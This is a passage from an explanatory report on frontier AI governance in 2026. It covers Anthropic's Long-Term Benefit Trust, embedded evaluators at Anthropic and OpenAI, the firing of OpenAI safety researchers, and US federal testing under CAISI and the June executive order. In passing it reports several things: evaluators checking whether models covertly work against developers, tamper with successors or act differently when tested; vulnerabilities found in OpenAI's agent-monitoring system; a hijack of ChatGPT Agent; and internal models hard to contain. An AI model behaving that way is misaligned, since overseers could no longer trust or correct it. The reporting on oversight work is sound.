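The Trust's designers included what they called a failsafe, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a law professor's analysis of this "kill switch", under which a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

Shareholders' power over the Trust depends on both the company's charter and the trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about earlier versions of the charter, found that a vote to modify the Trust had to reach a special "Transfer Approval Threshold". In the version Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes.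 He concluded that any means of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic made the trust agreement public on October 26, when it filed its prospectus. Before then, even a careful reader of the charter had to guess at the agreement's terms. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. It does not list a document called the Voting Agreement, which loops had also wanted to see because it might commit the Trust to choosing directors in a particular way.

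The listing makes it harder for investors to use such a failsafe by themselves. If the threshold were 75 per cent of the general vote, for example, Class A shareholders could not reach it alone, because they hold at most 49.9 per cent. The founders could reach it with about half of the Class A votes. Under any rule that counts votes this way, the founders could block the Trust's dissolution but would need substantial support from others to dissolve it.

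Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock ending up with someone who does not share the Trust's purpose. According to the Reuters report, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. That would be a weaker protection, because the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

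Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's prospectus lists the trustees' intended fields of expertise, with AI safety first, then national security, public policy and social enterprise. But the four trustees in office in October had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Stubbs may come closest to AI safety expertise, since he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and has written about making AI-assisted research reproducible.

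Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, and Bernanke for his experience of economies in disruption. Narasimhan, who sits on the board, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which is useful preparation for deciding whether a powerful product is safe enough to sell.

Trustees who mainly choose directors need sound judgement about people and institutions more than skill at testing models. But after an accident they would have to decide whether a director had ignored a clear warning or made a reasonable call on ambiguous data. Without a specialist among them, they would depend on experts to tell the difference, and many of the best-informed experts work for Anthropic. Filling the vacant seat with an experienced AI safety researcher would largely answer Mowshowitz's criticism.

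### Who should be able to overrule the Trust?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made a second, older criticism, warning that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees and that the terms were secret. Publishing the trust agreement largely deals with the secrecy. A commenter on that post distinguished between governance that is ineffective by design and governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. Whether stockholders can overrule the Trust is a question of design, while the months with an empty board seat were a failure in practice.

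The Trust's designers have a good reason for wanting an override. Five people who choose their own successors could make a serious mistake or come under the influence of someone with bad intentions, and without an override nobody could correct them. The designers also saw the Trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation, whose directors are normally chosen by stockholders. With the Trust in place, people who gain nothing from a higher share price choose most of the directors.

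The founders can now contest the trustees' appointment of directors, which is a problem because the directors' job is to supervise the founders. The founders include Amodei and Kaplan, who was appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. They need employees' support to contest an appointment, which is a real limit, but those employees work for the founders.

Anthropic defends the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If public shareholders demanded faster releases, the founders could vote them down, probably with the Trust's support. The arrangement protects well against that kind of pressure, but less well if the founders themselves want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, because the employees who might have to settle the dispute would include the people who built the model.

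## How much can outside evaluators, advisers and employees influence a decision?

No outside evaluator, paid adviser or ordinary employee can stop a frontier developer from releasing a model. Some safety staff can pause a test or a training run, but only under rules that executives wrote. These groups can still give decision-makers new information and can tell the public when a company's account looks wrong, and employees can refuse to do the work. The best recent example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence.

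### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which evaluators cannot judge from the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face incident happened too early for these pre-release tests to catch.

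METR had already tried a broader assessment in the spring. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence on whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control.

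An embedded assessor works inside the company, sometimes for months. How much that achieves depends on who pays, who chooses what to examine, what the assessor may see and who controls publication. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the exercise "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

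From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

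METR called the access Anthropic gave it, which included forecasts for a future model, "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic staff, because outsiders can't see that progress from public releases alone.

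Midway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion and could not require Anthropic to keep the check.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised it. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, so the gains may not carry over fully to open-ended work.

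The main public evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The public figures are therefore also consistent with only a modest speed-up. METR's own confidence rested partly on evidence it could not publish.

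METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for each researcher is compatible with a doubling of the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives a personal argument for how. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In outline, models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods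 must arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding methods requires both researchers and experiments, which count equally in Cotra's simple model. Tripling the output without extra computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra put the necessary gain at perhaps tenfold, though much more or less was plausible.

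Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, four days before the company announced that it had. METR may have influenced the announcement, but no public evidence establishes this. Anthropic warned investors on November 2, before METR published, though it had probably seen METR's findings by then, since the fieldwork had ended and the company had the right to redact the text.

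### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

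Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa describes him as the Responsible Scaling Officer, so McCandlish appears to have returned to the post that Jared Kaplan took over from him in 2024.

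Anthropic's reason is plausible. If it has found a faster way to train models, publishing the details would help its rivals accelerate too, which is the danger METR was studying. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which motive led the company to remove a particular number. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were acceptable in exchange for the report, and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give elected officials the evidence without revealing it to competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

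### Did METR's criticism change anything?

Anthropic acknowledged in its public Risk Report for August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version that METR read. It put its central estimate slightly under two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

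Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than its threshold of two, but readers would naturally have assumed that the company was further below it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

METR had been harsher about the February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but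 accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. This was real influence over the report, but not over the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had already released the model, and METR did not think it should have done otherwise.

Outside testing appears to have changed OpenAI's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the system in use, though METR had not verified this. Finding a specific flaw may be the easiest way for outsiders to influence a company, because engineers can fix it without an executive having to give up a launch.

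### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff for the job, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

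During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without this conflict of interest to review that person's work.

Gyges is right about authority, but the evidence on independence is more mixed. METR took no money for the November assessment and has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. Still, an evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to hold back some criticisms, and outsiders cannot tell how many it withheld. A larger staff would help with workload but would not solve this problem. Solving it would require a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

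### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, however, these evaluators have no legal authority.

Anthropic announced its programme on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

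Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

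These terms are better for the public than those of the acceleration assessment, which had begun in August and let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But if Anthropic interprets "model architectures" broadly, the term could cover many of the details that explain why its models are improving.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower, with initial assessments focused on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

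| Assessor | What it examines | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
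| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; a public report |

Apollo Research has the largest known team, with six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is the team whose models it studies. He also cited The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and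 Goodfire had turned it down.

Transluce has published the most detailed account of its terms with OpenAI. Its staff start in early December and stay for six weeks. They accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.

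Another condition bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public could therefore learn about a problem in a released model but not about a worse one in an internal model. This restriction is awkward because the programme's main justification is that dangers can arise before release.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives the full findings, and Transluce can take its concerns there directly. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and an unredacted report would give it an account that the company's managers did not write.

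### Who can the assessors talk to?

The critics object mainly to limits on assessors' conversations with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages.

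An engineer who had seen a monitoring system fail might want to tell Apollo privately. Under this rule, the company would learn of the contact before Apollo heard the details. Many engineers would say nothing, especially so soon after OpenAI had dismissed a colleague over his dealings with METR.

Even if the engineer spoke, Apollo could not publish the account without evidence of its own or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refused to confirm the information, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This rule has some merit because an informal remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a part in deciding which facts count as established.

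OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

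That may be true, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of the September commitment. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

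The programme could still grow, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Based on the terms known in early December, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to employee-like access.

### Paid experts and advisory councils

Frontier developers also consult outside specialists. For example, a biologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work in a laboratory, which few software engineers could do. The company normally chooses the specialist and sets the question. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can request this kind of expert study before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a specialist's finding can affect which safeguards OpenAI's framework requires.

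Advisory councils have a broader remit and usually see less of the evidence. OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council has left no public record of its advice. There is no well-documented case of a paid expert or an advisory council changing a decision to train or release a frontier model. Such cases may exist, since confidential advice leaves little record, but a company can also publicise a distinguished panel without revealing its advice or whether the company followed it.

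### How employees report a concern

Employees know more than any outsider, and most of their influence is informal. A researcher can argue with a manager, object to a risk assessment in writing or ask for another test. Formal channels are for cases where these efforts fail.

At Anthropic, staff report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also signs the decisions that an employee might want to challenge. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, complaints about breaches are handled through the company's general policy on raising concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for reporting suspected misalignment. Because these reports concern a model's behaviour, an employee can make one without accusing a colleague of breaking a rule.

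California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious safety risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and separately protects these employees from retaliation. The company must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The board therefore eventually hears about a serious concern, but a company can train and release a model between two quarterly updates.

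The usefulness of a reporting channel depends on how much authority the person receiving the reports has. OpenAI's responders noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue. More reports would not have helped unless someone had drawn a different conclusion from them.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety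 concerns or speaking out".

In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported Korbak's reply that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so "talking to METR" was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

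Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

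All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the policies were unfinished and that what they did had been normal a month earlier. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the relevant rules with their dates, even if it kept the details of each case private. Without that information, outsiders cannot know whether the company punished careless handling of secrets or enforced a new standard retroactively. It may have done both, since the three cases differ.

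The dismissals can affect safety whichever account is right. An evaluator inside a company learns much from employees willing to explain what the records mean. If those employees think a misjudged message could get them fired, they will send fewer messages. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise of employee-like access and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the list of approved employees is the kind of restriction they feared. It is unknown whether the dismissals led to it.

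### Resignations and staff doubts

An employee who loses an argument can leave and say why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure drew attention to his concerns, but the company also lost one of the people best placed to argue about them internally.

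Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI that spring had a more concrete result. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from them. That made it easier for others to speak but did not change what OpenAI did with any model.

Employees have far more power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they forced Sam Altman's return by threatening to quit. Employees have not used a similar threat to stop a release. Many own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind, and some believe that a less careful rival would take its place. Those who worry most may be the first to leave. Collective action on safety has so far been milder, such as the open letter on pacing AI development.

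On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

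Keeping such a model inside the company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but staff would still be working with a system they had struggled to control. Anthropic made a similar point in its response to Axios and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so his own views may have influenced the pause as much as his employees' doubts did.

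## Which US federal officials have a say, and on what authority?

No federal official has a general legal power to approve or forbid the release of a frontier model. Developers submit models for testing voluntarily, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can only report its findings. Officials have more leverage through powers that Congress created for other purposes, especially those over exports and government purchasing. In 2026 a government letter led one company to switch off its models worldwide, and officials blacklisted Anthropic over a dispute about military use. No federal safety test is known to have had comparable consequences.

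### Who holds the federal posts?

The date after each name marks an appointment, or an account that places the person in the post.

| Post | Holder | How chosen | Senate confirms? | Power over frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary | Howard Lutnick (December 2025) | President nominates | Yes | Oversees CAISI; controls exports |
| Director of CAISI | Vacant; Arvind Raman acting (July 2026) | Commerce Department appoints | No | Tests models by agreement |
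| Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios (November 2025) | President nominates | Yes | Advises the president |
| National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross (August 2025) | President nominates | Yes | Helps design federal testing |
| National security adviser | Marco Rubio, interim (May 2025) | President appoints | No | Advises and coordinates |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Joshua Rudd (March 2026) | President nominates | Yes | Decides which models federal testing covers |
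| Secretary of Defense, or "War" | Pete Hegseth (February 2026) | President nominates | Yes | Buys models; can exclude suppliers |
| Head of the Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton (October 2026) | President names | Not for this role | None announced |

The president can dismiss everyone in the table.

Michael Kratsios holds two titles, neither of which gives him authority over companies. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was established by statute to advise the president. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which does not require Senate confirmation. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) used both titles.

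On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order can change the term agencies use, but only Congress can change the wording of statutes that refer to artificial intelligence.

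David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days' work a year, and the Senate did not vote on his appointment. He then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has no regulatory power.

Sacks's influence outlasted his White House job. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). According to a source in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks then secured a shorter testing period of 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.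 He also got agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. Trump had not been keen on the earlier draft either, so he may have needed little persuading.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the group would coordinate federal work on AI and consult everyone from AI companies to religious organisations. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out.

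For now, the members have only the powers of their own jobs, and these vary widely. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive the public, which might include one that lied about its safety tests. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and does not regulate AI developers.

### How does CAISI test a model?

Congress has not passed a statute establishing CAISI. Lutnick set out its mandate in June 2025, when he relaunched the AI Safety Institute as CAISI. The centre was to be industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, develop guidelines, and evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards and has little experience of giving companies orders.

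OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating developers to five.

A developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, and sometimes again afterwards, often in a version with reduced safeguards. The testers concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI's agreements with developers are not public, so outsiders don't know how many days the testers are entitled to or what happens if a company sends a model late.

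The developer sees the results and can act on them. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. These were specific faults that could be fixed quickly, like the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring.

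The arrangement would face a much harder test if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release. CAISI cannot block a release, fine a developer or demand another month before launch. It could warn the company and other officials, and those officials would then have to decide whether any of their own powers applied.

The US centre for AI safety had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8 on ABC News. Congress began asking why in August. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

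Its leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and was still doing both jobs in early November.

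CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. A developer might reasonably want this because a clean result from a respected government laboratory would reassure customers, and CAISI cannot stop a launch.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is more serious than it would have been a year earlier, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone has toned down the reports as long as they stay private.

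### What did the June executive order change?

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It shifted responsibility for federal AI testing from the Commerce Department towards the security agencies. It also gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to complete two tasks.

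The order called for a classified process to measure how good models are at cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that level after consulting several other officials, including Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. Commerce is consulted on the design of the process, through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI or list Commerce among those the NSA must consult about a particular model.

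The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. If testers found on September 20 that the model could shut down a power grid, they could tell the developer and argue for a smaller group of partners, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

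It also covers only hacking risks. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's separate agreements remain the main federal route for testing biological risks before release.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order stressed that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. However, TechTarget warned that taking part might be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. It also expected the reviews to slow some releases.

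### Who is in the testing programme?

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not release the document or say how the framework would measure models or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also relied on an official's account. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one detail, an exemption for lower-cost "open" models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

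The exemption makes some sense, because a small company that publishes a cheap model could struggle with a classified review, and such a model will usually be less capable than the best commercial ones. But if a cheap open model turned out to be unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, only a review before release would have helped, since anyone can download the weights once they are published.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing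 system. Conner could not establish which models the arrangement covered, who had access to the framework, or whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since details of how the NSA measures hacking ability could help hackers. The case seems weaker for keeping secret the list of participants, the length of the review or the rules for using the results.

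Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which came out of a White House lunch on September 29. The four-point plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying.

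"Morally binding" is a weak phrase for a legal document, but the promise may still be partly enforceable. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, Ferguson's commission could treat that as deception. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor and then ignored the findings.

### Can the government decide who gets a model?

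Until the summer of 2026, the companies chose who got early access to their strongest models. Anthropic did this for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have the latest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the companies to the government.

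A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. That can be true even if the rest of the report is right, because the June order provides for the government and the developer to choose early partners together. An official can therefore object to a name on the list without formally approving or refusing anything. A company's ability to resist such an objection depends on what else the government could do to it.

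In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, a government letter restricted who could use one company's models according to nationality. *The Captured Exception*, by harmoniousdiscourse, recounts that the company had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off worldwide. The company appears to have been Anthropic. Around the beginning of July, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos, while the public was still waiting for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the situation an "ad hoc licensing regime".

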